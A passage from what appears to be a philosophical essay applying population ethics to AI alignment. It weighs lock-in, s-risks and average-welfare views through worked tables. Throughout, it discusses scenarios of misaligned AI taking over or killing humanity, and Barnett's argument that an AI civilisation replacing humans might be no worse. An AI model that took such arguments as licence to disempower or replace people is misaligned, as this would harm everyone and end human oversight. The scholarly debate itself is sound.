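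Mogensen suggests an explanation like Thomas's, that a new person's happiness can justify creating that person but never requires it. Combined with the asymmetry, this implies that we have a duty to prevent values that make later lives miserable, and that we may, but need not, prevent values that make them mediocre.

Hiroko's case seems to appeal partly because people are free to decide whether and when to have children, a freedom that officials writing a constitution for everyone born in the next 10,000 years don't have. A closer comparison is Parfit's example of a community that uses up its resources to live slightly better for two centuries, after which people live much worse for many centuries. It is hard to believe that the community did nothing wrong just because its victims would not otherwise have been born. Mogensen's argument is more convincing about donors, since few people think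 anyone has a duty to give to one particular cause. But a donor who wants to do as much good as possible would still have a reason to choose alignment, because Mogensen grants that the happier future is better.

### The cost of ignoring later people

A stricter critic can deny that the happier future is better at all. In *How to neglect the long term*, Wilkinson (2023) examines what this critic has to give up. The next table adapts one of his examples. Each column after the first represents a possible person, and an "okay" life is still worth living.

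| Outcome | Paul | Fay | Finn | Gita | Gus | Hugo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Great | Okay | Okay | – | – | – |
| B | Okay | – | – | Great | Great | – |
| C | – | Great | – | Okay | – | Okay |

Paul is alive today, and Gita and Fay might live later. A is the outcome of prioritizing the present, and B is the outcome of prioritizing the future. If we compare outcomes only by the people who exist in both, A is better than B because Paul is better off in A. B is better than C because Gita is better off in B, and C is better than A because Fay is better off in C. Each outcome is therefore worse than one of the others, so the ranking is circular.

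The critic could avoid the circle by counting only people who are alive now. But then it matters when a person lives, even if the same people have equally good lives. More generally, Wilkinson proves that anyone who insists that outcomes like B are never better than outcomes like A has to reject at least one of the following principles:

- If the same people exist in two outcomes, and some are better off in one while nobody is worse off, that outcome is better.
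- Any two outcomes with the same number of people can be compared.
- If one outcome is at least as good as a second, and the second is at least as good as a third, the first is at least as good as the third.

This is not quite a refutation, because some defenders of narrow views already reject the second principle. They think outcomes with different people can't be compared. And Thomas thinks the asymmetry conflicts with a principle much like the third, though his principle is about what we ought to choose. But the second principle is hard to reject, because rejecting it means that a future of great lives is no better than a future of barely decent ones if the people are different.

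Wilkinson then adds risk. Suppose a million later people could either have great lives for certain or take a one in a thousand chance of fantastic lives, with okay lives otherwise. If the gap between fantastic and great is more than 999 times the gap between great and okay, the gamble gives each of them more expected welfare, so it seems better than the certainty of great lives. If the certainty of great lives is in turn better than a sure benefit to the present, then so is the gamble.

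Nobody has experienced a life that much better than a great one, so it is reasonable to distrust this step. Another of Wilkinson's arguments avoids such a precise comparison. It assumes only that a tiny drop in the probability of success is worth accepting for a large enough gain, and repeats the trade until the probability has fallen to one in a thousand. But his results show only that some small chance of a good enough future could outweigh a benefit to the present, not that alignment work offers such a chance. He concludes that critics should dispute the facts instead. The results are also about which outcomes are better, so Mogensen could accept them all and still deny that we have a duty.

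### Which values are better?

Anyone who wants to influence the values of the far future has to know which values are better. Forethought makes this point against people who think preventing extinction is the only long-term effect we can predict. An AI that disempowered or killed humanity would probably build a large civilisation. To call this bad in the long run, we have to judge that its civilisation would be worse than ours, which is the same kind of judgement as preferring American dominance to Chinese dominance.

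Greaves and MacAskill consider the objection that someone in the Middle Ages trying to benefit the far future could easily have supported spreading Christianity by force and never have thought of science. They reply that we can only act on our best estimates, that those estimates can allow for considerations nobody has thought of yet, and that safety research is more likely to make AI safer than more dangerous. This is a fair answer to worries about unforeseen side effects, but it is less reassuring about values, because the medieval reformer was wrong about the values he wanted to make permanent.

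It is hard to say whether a religious or a secular world would be better in the year 5000, but a regime that tortures its subjects is clearly worse than one that doesn't. Wide and narrow views agree about such clear cases, since these involve lives that are bad for the people living them.

For the rest, the obvious policy is to postpone the decision. *Beyond Existential Risk* suggests making major treaties lapse unless countries renew them, temporarily banning claims to resources in space, and preventing any one country or company from controlling AGI. Governments could also pay for more research into the question before they act. But *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* objects that MacAskill's own plan needs a central power strong enough to halt change for a while and limit competition between values, and that power might never step down.

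*Beyond Existential Risk* describes a case in which terrorists have weapons that give them a 1% chance of wiping out humanity this century. A strong world government would remove the risk, but it would also be more authoritarian and make the future 5% less valuable at every later time. On the total view, creating the government would be worse, since the expected value of the future would fall from 99% of what it could have been to 95%. On Thomas's wide view, the loss is slightly bigger, because the extra 1% chance that later people exist doesn't count in the government's favour. A narrow view favours the government if only later generations would feel the loss, because the government would save up to 80 million living people in expectation and harm only people whose welfare the view doesn't count.

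### When alignment helps a dictator

The first step in making a constitution permanent is to align an AGI with it. Rulers can't use an AI to make their values permanent unless it obeys them, so successful alignment research makes this kind of lock-in easier.

Suppose, for illustration, that later people would each have a welfare of 20 under a misaligned AI. If alignment succeeds, they would each have 80 if power is widely shared, but −50 if a dictator controls the AI. On a wide view, with the same number of people in each case, alignment improves later lives on average as long as the chance of a dictator is below about 46%.

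On a narrow view with the asymmetry, nobody has a duty to pursue alignment in order to create the good lives at 80. The people at 20 under the misaligned AI have no complaint, since their lives are worth living and they would not otherwise exist. The only later people who could complain are the dictator's subjects. So in this example, any chance of a dictator makes the interests of later people count against alignment work. The case for it has to rest on what misalignment would do to people alive now.

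Someone with a narrow view should therefore care a great deal about who will control an aligned AI. On this view, laws that stop any single leader from commanding an army of AIs could do more for later generations than another advance in making AI systems obey.

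## AI minds make up most of the future

The later people in the lock-in examples were human. But an AI that took over would have little need for human workers, and it could run its economy and settle other planets with minds like its own. Humans might die out, or survive as a tiny minority, while artificial minds filled the galaxy. If those minds can be happy or miserable, their welfare must count morally. The total view gives the weakest reason to prevent a universe full of happy machines, even though it gives the strongest reason to prevent an empty one.

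### If the AI minds flourish

In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* (2024), Matthew Barnett argued that on the total view the value of alignment work is very uncertain and plausibly close to zero. He thinks people who apply Bostrom's argument to AI confuse two kinds of disaster. An asteroid that killed everyone would leave an empty planet. A superintelligence that killed everyone would probably go on to build a civilisation, so the loss is the difference between its civilisation and ours. Step by step, the argument is this:

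1. On the total view, a happy life counts the same whether a human or an AI lives it.
2. Misaligned AIs would probably be conscious, or would at least have preferences that can be satisfied.
3. They would spread through space much as people would have done.
4. People would not clearly use the same resources to produce more welfare.
5. So it is unclear whether replacing a human future with an AI one makes the universe worse.

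For the second step, Barnett points out that consciousness seems to have evolved separately in humans and octopuses, whose last common ancestor was a primitive flatworm more than 530 million years ago. Most theories explain consciousness by the way a brain processes information, and a computer might process it in the same way. The usual example of a misaligned AI is one that turns everything into paperclips, but that AI might enjoy making them as much as a collector enjoys a luxury watch.

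For the fourth step, he observes that few people are total utilitarians. Most spend their money on themselves and their families. When people create other conscious creatures in large numbers, they usually do it to use them, as with farm animals. Many would also rather preserve a wilderness than cover it with data centres full of happy minds. AIs trained on human writing would pick up our moral concepts, and might not pick up all of these preferences. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, he compares such AIs to human children, who also get some control of the future without sharing their parents' exact values. (Paul Christiano has replied to comparisons of this kind that an AI might be just as much like a corporation, and that we would not want to leave the galaxies to an automated PepsiCo.)

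Barnett thinks the case for alignment is much clearer on two other views. Someone who cares mainly about people now alive should want AIs that share the human wish not to die. So should someone who wants the human species to continue for its own sake, though Barnett rejects this view as a prejudice in favour of one species. But the second person might delay a cure for ageing by a century to cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point, which the first would find appalling.

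Hard person-affecting views generally support alignment here because the AI minds are contingent people. Their happiness creates no duty to bring them into existence, and it cannot justify killing anyone to make room for them. On a soft view, their happiness can make the killing permissible, and on the total view it can even make the killing a duty. Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate was 10²⁴ future beings. With that many future beings, an AI civilisation better than ours by one part in a hundred trillion would outweigh the deaths of all eight billion people alive today.

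### Would people use the future better?

The best reply to Barnett is that deliberate efforts to create good lives could produce most of the future's welfare. Most of the computing in an advanced economy might produce very little welfare, whereas minds designed to be happy could produce a great deal. If people devote 1% of their resources to creating good lives, and this yields a thousand times as much welfare per unit as ordinary economic activity, that 1% produces about ten times as much welfare as the other 99%. The selfishness of most people would then matter much less than whether people or AIs would put more resources into deliberately creating good lives.

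One critic of Barnett's argument used a toy model with a million possible sets of values. Humans hold a thousand of them, including the total view. An AI aligned with all of humanity gives each of those thousand a weight of one in a thousand. A misaligned AI draws its values at random from the million, so the total view gets an expected weight of one in a million, however many sets the AI draws. In this model, alignment is therefore a thousand times better for anyone who already holds the total view.

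Barnett answered that the same reasoning would make us dread our grandchildren, who will also have different values. Hardly anyone was a utilitarian five hundred years ago. The critic replied that we share far more with future humans than with a misaligned AI, including pleasure, pain and empathy, which probably help explain why anyone becomes a utilitarian. The critic seems right, but the difference is one of degree. An AI trained on human writing does not get its values at random, so the advantage of alignment is probably much smaller than a thousand to one.

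Another reply is that people who keep control can still create AI successors later, if they would be better heirs, whereas a misaligned AI would be unlikely to give control back. Barnett objects that this option is valuable only if people would use it well, and that waiting has a drawback, because everyone now alive will die and be replaced by somebody anyway. The option still seems to have some value, since keeping control is the only reversible choice.

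Together, these replies make it somewhat more likely than not that a human-led future contains more welfare than an AI-led one. This is far from certain, but it would be a mistake to treat an uncertain difference as one near zero. In Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate, $100 spent on AI safety does as much good as saving a trillion lives. If the human future is just 1% better than the AI one, the $100 still does as much good as saving ten billion lives, and if the AI future is 1% better, it does that much harm. Someone who accepts the total view therefore has good reason to fund research into what AIs feel and want, because the stakes are enormous and they don't know which future is better.

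### What anyone knows about AI consciousness

In 2026 researchers still had no widely accepted test for consciousness in AI. A chatbot can describe feelings fluently, but it learned to do so from people's descriptions of their own, so its reports are weak evidence of consciousness. Even animals are hard to judge. Brauner and Grosse-Holz report in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* that the funder now called Coefficient Giving once put the probability that cows are conscious at 80%.

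The philosophical arguments mostly concern what is possible. *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* (2016) is an essay from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that studies the worst outcomes advanced AI could have. It points out that a computer could suffer if functionalism is true, meaning that a mind depends on what its parts do and not on what they are made of. Some philosophers who think consciousness can't be reduced to anything physical, such as David Chalmers, also allow for this possibility. The essay gives the example of a lifelike robot run by an exact working copy of a person's brain on a computer. The robot pleads with us to believe it is conscious, and most people would hesitate to dismiss the plea as a trick.

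However, today's AI systems are not copies of brains. An animal has to learn and act with the same brain, and pleasure and pain may have evolved to connect learning with action. During most of an AI system's training, a separate program adjusts the system from outside, and the system never receives the reward. The critic with the toy model gave about a 20% chance to the idea that feelings solve a problem that only evolved creatures have. If so, AIs could become far more capable than people without feeling anything.

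If some systems running today are conscious, they are present people, and a person-affecting view has to count them in full. The minds that a future AI might create would still be contingent.

### One rule for both kinds of future

Suppose many of the AI minds suffer. The asymmetry makes this case very different from the one where they are happy, because it implies a duty to prevent bad lives but no duty to create good ones. Thomas's wide and hard view covers both cases. As in the example of Adam, it adds up the change in welfare for necessary people, the change for equal numbers of contingent people on each side, and the welfare of any surplus people if that is negative. For risky choices, it uses expected numbers and counts each contingent person at the average welfare for their option, which is the expected total welfare divided by the expected number.

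The rule can use expected numbers because of the three principles behind Thomas's proof. The first is that a choice should depend only on each person's chances of each combination of results. The second is that, however chance turns out, how many people get each combination matters, but who they are does not. The third is that adding exact duplicates of everyone should change nothing.

Suppose ten people alive now can do extra alignment work that lowers the chance of an AI takeover from 20% to 10%, but reduces each of the ten's welfare by one unit. Any takeover would happen after the ten have died, so it would affect only later lives. Without a takeover, 100 people live later, with a welfare of 50 each. With a takeover, 1,100 AI minds live instead, with a welfare of 20 each if they flourish or −40 each if they suffer. Different individuals come to exist depending on whether the ten do the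 work.

| | Extra alignment work | No extra work |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to the ten people | 10 | 0 |
| Expected number of later minds | 200 | 300 |
| Their expected total welfare, if AI minds flourish | 6,700 | 8,400 |
| Their expected total welfare, if AI minds suffer | 100 | −4,800 |

If the later minds flourish, the ten people lose a total of 10 from the work. The smaller expected number of later minds is 200. Without the work, the later minds average 28, so 200 of them count for 5,600. With the work, 200 of them count for 6,700, a gain of 1,100. The surplus 100 minds count for nothing because their average is positive. Subtracting the ten people's loss leaves a net gain of 1,090 from the work.

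If the AI minds suffer, the average without the work is −16. Two hundred minds then count for −3,200, compared with a total of 100 if the work goes ahead, so the work gains 3,300. The surplus minds, which do count in this case, would add another −1,600 without the work, and avoiding that raises the gain to 4,900. Subtracting 10 for the work itself leaves a net gain of 4,890.

The next table compares this verdict with those of the total view and Thomas's other three theories.

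| View | AI minds flourish | AI minds suffer |
|---|---|---|
| Total | Do no extra work, by 1,710 | Do the work, by 4,890 |
| Wide and hard | Do the work, by 1,090 | Do the work, by 4,890 |
| Wide and soft | Either is permissible | Do the work, by 4,890 |
| Narrow, hard or soft | Do no extra work, by 10 | Do the work, by 4,390 |

In the first version, the total view opposes alignment work because it favours the larger population, even though the AI minds are less happy than the people they replace. The wide and hard view gives no weight to the extra numbers and favours the happier population. If each AI mind had a happiness level of 60, higher than the people's, this view would oppose the work too. The total view would instead favour the work if the chance that the AI minds feel anything were below about 22%.

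In the first version, the narrow views oppose the work only because it leaves the ten people slightly worse off. If a takeover would instead come early and take 40 from each of them, lowering its chance by ten percentage points would save them an expected 40 in total. The narrow and hard view would then favour the work by 30. The narrow and soft view would permit either choice, because the larger number of happy AI minds offsets the benefit to the ten. The total view would still oppose the work by 1,670.

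Thomas ends with a similar comparison of three options for the present generation: do nothing, make a sacrifice to remove a small risk of extinction, or make the same sacrifice to remove an equally small risk of a "drab" future, in which a vast population has lives barely worth living on average, some of them bad. All four of his theories rule out doing nothing, and all four allow removing the risk of the drab future, since its bad lives could far outnumber the people now alive. Only the soft theories allow removing the risk of extinction, and none requires it. In his talk on the paper, he concludes that a great many views would support reducing the number and severity of bad future lives, even if this left the present generation somewhat worse off.

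### How an AI could cause vast suffering

Suffering-focused views go further than the asymmetry. On a moderate version, a unit of suffering might count ten times as much as a unit of happiness. On the strictest version, no amount of happiness can make up for severe suffering. A future might contain 10³⁵ happy beings and 10²⁵ miserable ones. On the total view, the misery would barely matter, because there would be ten billion happy beings for every miserable one. But there would also be about a hundred trillion miserable beings for every human who has ever lived, and a suffering-focused altruist would see this future as a catastrophe.

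Researchers call such outcomes suffering risks, or s-risks. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* distinguishes harm that is a side effect of pursuing some large goal, harm that somebody intends, and harm that happens naturally without anyone's involvement. *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* describes four ways in which an AI might cause suffering on this scale:

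- It might use conscious workers to settle space, and not care how they feel.
- Its makers might succeed only partly in giving it good values, so that it fills the universe with minds but misjudges whether they are happy.
- It might study evolution by simulating whole planets, and so repeat millions of years of human and animal suffering.
- It might go to war with another civilisation, with conscious minds on at least one side.

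Most of these involve indifference rather than cruelty. Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue that we should expect this, since an AI might want countless things and very few of them are the exact opposite of what we want. Factory farming is a good precedent, because people built it to get cheap meat, not to hurt animals. If the cause is indifference, the first danger also looks fairly easy to reduce. Evolution may have made pain more intense than pleasure, but someone designing a mind need not copy that, and even slight concern for the workers could be enough to give them good lives.

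Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, argue that suffering risks are about as severe and as probable as extinction risks, and that people with many different values share an interest in preventing them. They think superintelligence could cause such suffering or remedy it. An AI with decent values might, for example, stop others from mistreating conscious machines, or find ways to reduce wild animal suffering that nobody can relieve today.

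The probability claim is the weakest part of this case, because nobody has data on any of these scenarios. *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* itself says we should expect most future suffering to come from a few rare outcomes, much as a few huge wars account for most war deaths. *Facing Up to the Worst*, a course invitation from the Center for Reducing Suffering, raises the question of whether the more speculative scenarios come close to Pascal's mugging, in which a tiny chance of a fantastic outcome overrides every ordinary consideration. Anyone who rejects the argument from 10²⁴ happy lives on those grounds should be just as wary of an argument from 10²⁵ miserable ones.

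### When survival brings suffering too

A long human future would also contain some terrible lives, so extinction seems welcome if we have a duty to avoid creating bad lives but no duty to create good ones. Thomas replies that happy lives can justify creating a population without requiring us to create it. He supports this with the case of Eve, who will have a wonderful life if a coin lands heads or tails and a slightly bad one if it lands on its edge. Hardly anyone thinks it is wrong to create her. Thomas's three principles imply that we must treat one person's small chance of a bad life the same way as a large population with a small share of bad lives, so if we may create Eve, we may let humanity continue.

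Soft views extend this reply to losses for people who already exist. Thomas finds it puzzling that good lives could justify creating some bad ones but not some loss to existing people. On a soft view, the present generation may therefore make sacrifices so that humanity survives, even though some later people will have miserable lives.

Other defenders of the asymmetry are neutral about extinction. Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition*, favours the position that human extinction, other things being equal, makes things neither better nor worse. On this view, what matters is doing the best we can for each person who does or will exist. Knutsson replies that people who find this incredible are probably thinking of the value of cultures, knowledge or the species itself, which has no bearing on whether we have a duty to create happy lives. This neutrality does not excuse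 a reckless AI company, because other things are not equal if extinction involves the deaths of eight billion people.

None of these replies will satisfy someone with a strict suffering-focused view, who thinks happy lives can't justify any suffering. But Brauner and Grosse-Holz point out that even this person has to ask what would replace humanity. Suppose Ana thinks a human civilisation spread across space would contain so much suffering that its value would be −100, where an empty universe is zero. The deaths themselves would be her only reason to prevent a pandemic that would kill everyone. A misaligned AI is different because it would also spread through space. If its civilisation would be worth −300 with conscious workers and zero without them, Ana should prefer human survival if the chance of conscious workers is above one in three.

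A suffering-focused view can support alignment while opposing other work against extinction, although the figures could easily support the opposite conclusion. If the machines feel nothing, Ana would be relieved by their takeover once the killing was over. *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* accepts that lifeless machinery spreading through space would be much better than other plausible outcomes, even with every human dead.

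She might hope that later generations will look into the matter and decide against settling space. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think the option to stop adds little value, because people wise enough to stop for moral reasons would probably have settled space fairly humanely, while the indifferent or malicious rulers who would do the most damage would not stop. In their model, where the value of the future probably lies between −0.9 and 0.9, the option adds only 0.07.

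### Which alignment work these views favour

If bad lives matter most, the worst result of alignment research may be partial success. Suppose a project raises the chance of full success from 50% to 60%, but also raises the chance of a half-aligned AI that fills the universe with unhappy minds from 5% to 10%. The remaining possibility is failure, in which unconscious machines take over, and the project makes this less likely. If the later lives are worth 100 after full success and zero after failure, the project does good on the total view only if the half-aligned future is no worse than −200. Leaving aside the effects on people now alive, Thomas's narrow theories set the same limit, but they permit a project that meets it rather than require it. A stricter view, on which happy lives can never make up for bad ones, opposes the project unless it benefits people now alive enough.

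This is a reason to favour safeguards that make a failed AI harmless over techniques that bring an AI most of the way to human values. Sotala and Gloor expect some ordinary safety work to prevent vast suffering as well, and suggest that other safeguards might target suffering specifically. For example, a developer could forbid a system from creating conscious minds until someone can tell whether those minds are happy.

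The Center on Long-Term Risk currently concentrates on conflict between AI systems and on how to make them cooperate. Ordinary alignment would not prevent such conflict, since two AIs that each obey a ruthless owner could still fight or threaten each other. It also would not protect conscious AI workers from owners who don't care about them. That would require laws on how to treat artificial minds. *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* suggests promoting concern for suffering among whoever is likely to set the goals of advanced AI, but adds that their concern may make no difference if nobody has worked out how to give an AI the goals its makers intend. Even altruists focused on suffering therefore have a reason to want the technical problem solved.

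A narrow view seems to give no reason against creating minds that suffer a good deal but still have lives worth living, because they have no complaint about existing. Pummer, in *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, argues that we can have a duty to bring about lives with less suffering instead of different lives with more, even if all of them are worth living. If he is right, the makers of conscious machines should remove whatever suffering they can from the design, even if each machine's pleasures would already outweigh its pains.

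## A long future is lost, judged by average welfare

On Thomas's wide and hard view, a smaller population of happier later minds can be better than a larger, less happy one. The average view also favors higher average happiness over numbers, but the average includes everyone who ever lives, even people who died long ago.

About 100 billion people have been born so far. Suppose each has a lifetime welfare of 10, except that if humanity dies out soon, the eight billion now alive get only 5 because they die early. The table gives the average welfare of everyone in each history.

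| History | Average welfare |
|---|---|
| Extinction soon | 9.6 |
| 10¹¹ later people at 50 | 30 |
| 10¹⁶ later people at 50 | 49.9996 |
| 10¹⁹ later people at 50 | 49.9999996 |
| 10¹⁶ later people at 5 | 5.00005 |

Judged by average welfare, a long future with an average of 50 is far better than extinction, but one with an average of 5 is far worse than extinction, even though everyone in it has a life worth living and extinction cuts eight billion lives short. On the total view, both long futures are better than extinction, and the one at 5 contains over 50,000 times as much welfare as a history that ends now.

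Making the better future a thousand times larger raises the average by only 0.0004 points. Half of the possible gain comes from the first 100 billion later people, who would be born within about a thousand years at ten billion births a century. Bostrom's astronomical numbers of future people therefore add almost nothing to the case against extinction. But extinction would still be a disaster, because it would prevent a 40-point rise in an average that is 10 so far.

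Survival raises the average only if later people have a welfare level above about 9.6. If medicine and wealth keep improving, later people should pass that level easily. But someone who judges by average welfare and expects later lives to be decent but worse than past ones has to conclude that an early end would be better.

### What a misaligned AI does to the average

If an AI kills everyone and leaves the universe empty, average welfare is 10 instead of the 50 it would be in the human future. If the AI fills the galaxy with minds of its own, the result depends on their average welfare. At 60, the outcome is better than the human future. At 20, it is much worse than the human future but better than an empty universe, and at 5 it is worse than both. Once there are quadrillions of these minds, their exact number hardly matters. The eight billion deaths hardly matter either, since they lower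 the average by about four millionths of a point if 10¹⁶ minds follow. Anyone who thinks the killing is wrong whatever comes afterwards needs a separate principle, as on the total view.

If an AI or a dictator permanently imposes values that lower later people's welfare from 50 to 5, the average falls by 45 points. On the average view, that is worse than extinction, whereas on the total view extinction is worse. The average view therefore strongly supports work to influence which values prevail. Wilkinson points out that a better long-run future can have higher total welfare, higher average welfare and less inequality all at once, and it is hard to deny that such a change is an improvement.

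### Averaging each generation separately

The philosopher Kalle Grill has defended a different average view, which adds up the average lifetime welfare of the people born in each period. Tarsney, Geruso and Spears (2023) criticise this view in *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies*. Suppose the 10¹⁶ later people come in a million generations of ten billion each. If their average welfare is 50, they add 50 million to the sum. If it is 5, they add five million. Extinction adds nothing, so on this view even the mediocre future is far better than extinction.

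On Grill's view, a future is better if it lasts longer, but not if more people are alive at once. Settling other galaxies therefore matters only if it helps civilisation last or improves people's lives. Even so, cutting the risk of extinction by one in a million has an expected value of 50 points, five times the average welfare of the present generation. This makes the argument for alignment work nearly as strong as it is on the total view.

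Economists often use a similar measure for convenience. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) describes a model with a setting that ranges from average utility in each period to total utility. Averaging makes the model discount the future more steeply if the population is growing, but the setting has no effect on the discounting if the population is constant.

Grill's view can favour a change that harms everyone. Suppose Jo has 21 and Kim has 31, both born in the first period, and Ian, born in the second, has 11. The averages for the two periods are 26 and 11, which add up to 37. If Jo is instead born in the second period and all three people are worse off by one, the averages become 30 and 15, which add up to 45. Tarsney and colleagues consider this objection decisive, and it is hard to see how a defender could answer it. Averaging over all of history avoids the problem.

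### Two ways to handle risk

The average view also needs a rule for uncertain outcomes. The obvious one is to weight the average welfare in each possible history by that history's probability. If there is a 20% risk of extinction and the future otherwise has a welfare of 50, the expected average is 41.9. Cutting the risk to 10% raises it to 46.

Thomas shows that his three principles for risky choices lead to another rule, which divides expected total welfare by the expected number of people. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2020) reach the same rule by valuing a person's prospects on the assumption that the person exists. The ratio is 49.9995 when the risk is 20%, and cutting the risk to 10% adds 0.00006. The rule also shrinks the value of everything else, because it divides all welfare by an enormous expected population, so this small gain does not imply indifference to extinction.

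A fairer test is a donor's choice between alignment work and malaria nets. The next table assumes a 20% risk of extinction, a future of 10¹⁶ people with a welfare of 50 each if humanity survives, and a welfare gain of 10 for each of the 222,000 children whom $1 billion of nets would save.

| What the donor counts | Cut in extinction risk needed to match the nets |
|---|---|
| Only the welfare of people alive today | 6 in 100,000 |
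| Expected average of people alive today and later | 1 in a million |
| Expected average of everyone in history | 1 in 10 million |
| Thomas's ratio for everyone in history | 4 in 10 million |
| Total welfare | 4 in a trillion |

Lewis's assumed cut of one in a million is more than enough under either rule for averaging over history. So if the future will be much better than the past, the average view can put alignment ahead of malaria nets without relying on the size of the future. Making the future a thousand times larger would change only the last row.

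The expected average gives this result for a strange reason. If humanity dies out soon, the children are a larger share of everyone who ever lives, so saving them raises the average a hundred thousand times more than if humanity has a long future. Most of the expected gain from saving them therefore comes from the possibility of early extinction. If the risk of extinction were 5% instead of 20%, saving them would count for about a quarter as much, even though their lives would be the same.

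*Average Utilitarianism Implies Solipsistic Egoism* applies this reasoning to an extreme case. Ava thinks there is a one in a billion chance that she is the only mind in existence, and that otherwise there are 10¹⁸ minds. She can take one unit of welfare for herself or give a thousand others a thousand units each. Taking the unit raises expected average welfare about a thousand times more than helping the others, because she would be the whole population if she were alone. On Thomas's ratio she should help the others, because a unit of welfare counts the same however many minds there are.

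But the ratio has a worse problem for decisions about AI, which is that it can favor a reckless project. Suppose a project would raise later people's welfare from 50 to 51 and the risk of extinction from 1% to 50%. The project is a terrible idea judged by the expected average, which falls from 49.6 to 30.3, but a good one judged by the ratio, which rises from almost 50 to almost 51.

*Ex-Post Average Utilitarianism Can Be Worse for All Affected* (Gustafsson and Spears, 2023) presents a simple case against expected average welfare. In the table, a fair coin decides who exists and how well off they are. The choice is between A and B, or between C and D.

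| Option | Heads | Tails | Expected average | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Ann 1, Bob 1 | Bob 7 | 4 | 3 |
| B | Ann 1, Bob 9 | Bob 1 | 3 | 3.7 |
| C | Ann 5, Bob 5 | Bob 1 | 3 | 3.7 |
| D | Ann 6 | Ann 2, Bob 2 | 4 | 3.3 |

Ann's situation is the same in A and B, and Bob's prospects are clearly better in B, yet the expected average is higher in A. Between C and D, the average is higher in D however the coin lands, but the ratio is higher in C. Gustafsson and Spears designed the second case as an objection to a rule that averages people's individual expectations, but it is also an objection to Thomas's ratio.

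### Adding animals and aliens

For extinction, the two rules nearly agree once the average includes enough creatures that our choices don't affect. Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, call these creatures the background population. If N of them have an average welfare of a, adding n later people at welfare w changes the overall average by

n(w − a) / (N + n)

When n is much larger than N, this is close to w − a, so adding more people hardly changes it. When N is much larger than n, it is close to n(w − a)/N, so doubling the number of later people almost doubles it. Dividing by N doesn't affect how the options rank, so in this second case the average view works like a total view that counts only the amount by which each life exceeds a. Philosophers call this a critical-level view.

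Suppose there are ten billion people at welfare 1, and we can either double their welfare or create another 100 billion people at 1.5. If nobody else has ever lived, doubling gives an average of 2 and creating people gives 1.45. Now add ten billion people who lived long ago with a welfare of 0. Doubling then gives an average of 1 and creating people gives 1.33, so creating people becomes the better option.

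The real background population could be very large. Tarsney and Thomas assume that at least 10¹¹ wild mammals have been alive at any time since the dinosaurs died out 66 million years ago, and that a tenth of them died each year. That makes 6.6 × 10¹⁷ past mammals. Counting all vertebrates over 500 million years gives 5 × 10²⁰. If each mammal is weighted relative to a person by its lifespan and number of cortical neurons, so that a mouse counts for less than a person, the mammal total falls to about 10¹³.

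The next table uses the expected average and the same assumptions about nets as before.

| Background | Rise in the average from 10¹⁶ people at 50 | Rise from twice as many | Cut in risk needed to match nets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹¹ humans at 10 | 40 | 40 | 1 in 10 million |
| 10¹³ at 0 (mammals, weighted) | 49.95 | 49.98 | 1 in a billion |
| 6.6 × 10¹⁷ at 0 (mammals, counted equally) | 0.75 | 1.47 | 4 in a trillion |

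The required cut is the same as on the total view if all mammals count equally. With the weighted count, the size of the future still hardly matters, but preventing extinction is about a hundred times as important as when only humans count.

Past animals can't have this effect if the future holds far more than 10¹⁶ people, as it might if humanity settles other galaxies. The background population would then have to include aliens to have the effect. The universe appears to be at least a hundred times larger than the part we could ever reach, so if civilisations are common, about 99% of them are beyond our influence. Tarsney and Thomas admit that this is entirely speculative.

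Variable-value views behave similarly. They multiply average welfare by a number that grows with the population but levels off, so they resemble the total view for small populations and the average view for large ones. If that number is n/(n + 10¹¹), extinction soon is worth 9.6 × ½, or 4.8, and the long future, with average welfare of 5, is worth 5, so survival is slightly better. If the number levels off much sooner, at n/(n + 10⁹), extinction soon is worth 9.5 and is again better than survival. Tarsney and Thomas prove that these views also become critical-level views when the background population is large enough, though how large it must be depends on the formula.

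### Who is in the background

A large background makes humanity's survival either very good or very bad. The next table shows whether adding later people raises the average.

| Background | Later people at 50 | Later people at 5 | Later people at −5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wild animals at −10 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Wild animals at 0 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Thriving aliens at 60 | No | No | No |

In the last row, a larger human future does more harm, so the average view gives a powerful reason against ensuring humanity's survival. In the first row, survival is good even if later lives are worse than nothing. Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, thinks the first row may describe our situation, since most animals that have ever lived were wild and may well have suffered more than they enjoyed. Aliens could change the average. Astronomers estimate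 that the observable universe has about 10²⁰ Earth-like planets, but nobody has found a sign of life on any of them. One possible explanation is that complex animals are common and technological civilisations are rare. The background would then consist mostly of animals, and the case for survival would be strong.

The case for alignment would not necessarily be equally strong, because a misaligned AI might create many minds. For example, the alternatives might be 10¹⁶ people with welfare of 50 and 10¹⁸ AI minds with welfare of 20. If the background population includes only past humans, the human future is clearly better, with an average of about 50 rather than 20. If it also includes past mammals, the human future raises the average by 0.75 and the AI future raises it by 12. A large background population therefore makes extinction matter as much as it does on the total view, but it also brings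 back Barnett's doubt about whether human control is better than a larger population of happy machines.

### Objections to the average view

The best-known objection is that the average view can favour adding miserable lives. Suppose ten people have a welfare of 10. Adding one person at −1 lowers the average to 9, while adding two people at 1 lowers it to 8.5, so the view favours adding the miserable person. The same problem affects how the view ranks AI disasters. If 100 billion past humans had a welfare of 10, an AI that creates a billion tormented minds at −40 lowers the average to about 9.5, while one that creates 10¹⁶ modestly happy minds at 5 lowers it to about 5, so the view ranks the torment as better. Defenders can deny that any level of welfare is really negative, as Gustafsson and Spears note, but that is hard to believe about torment.

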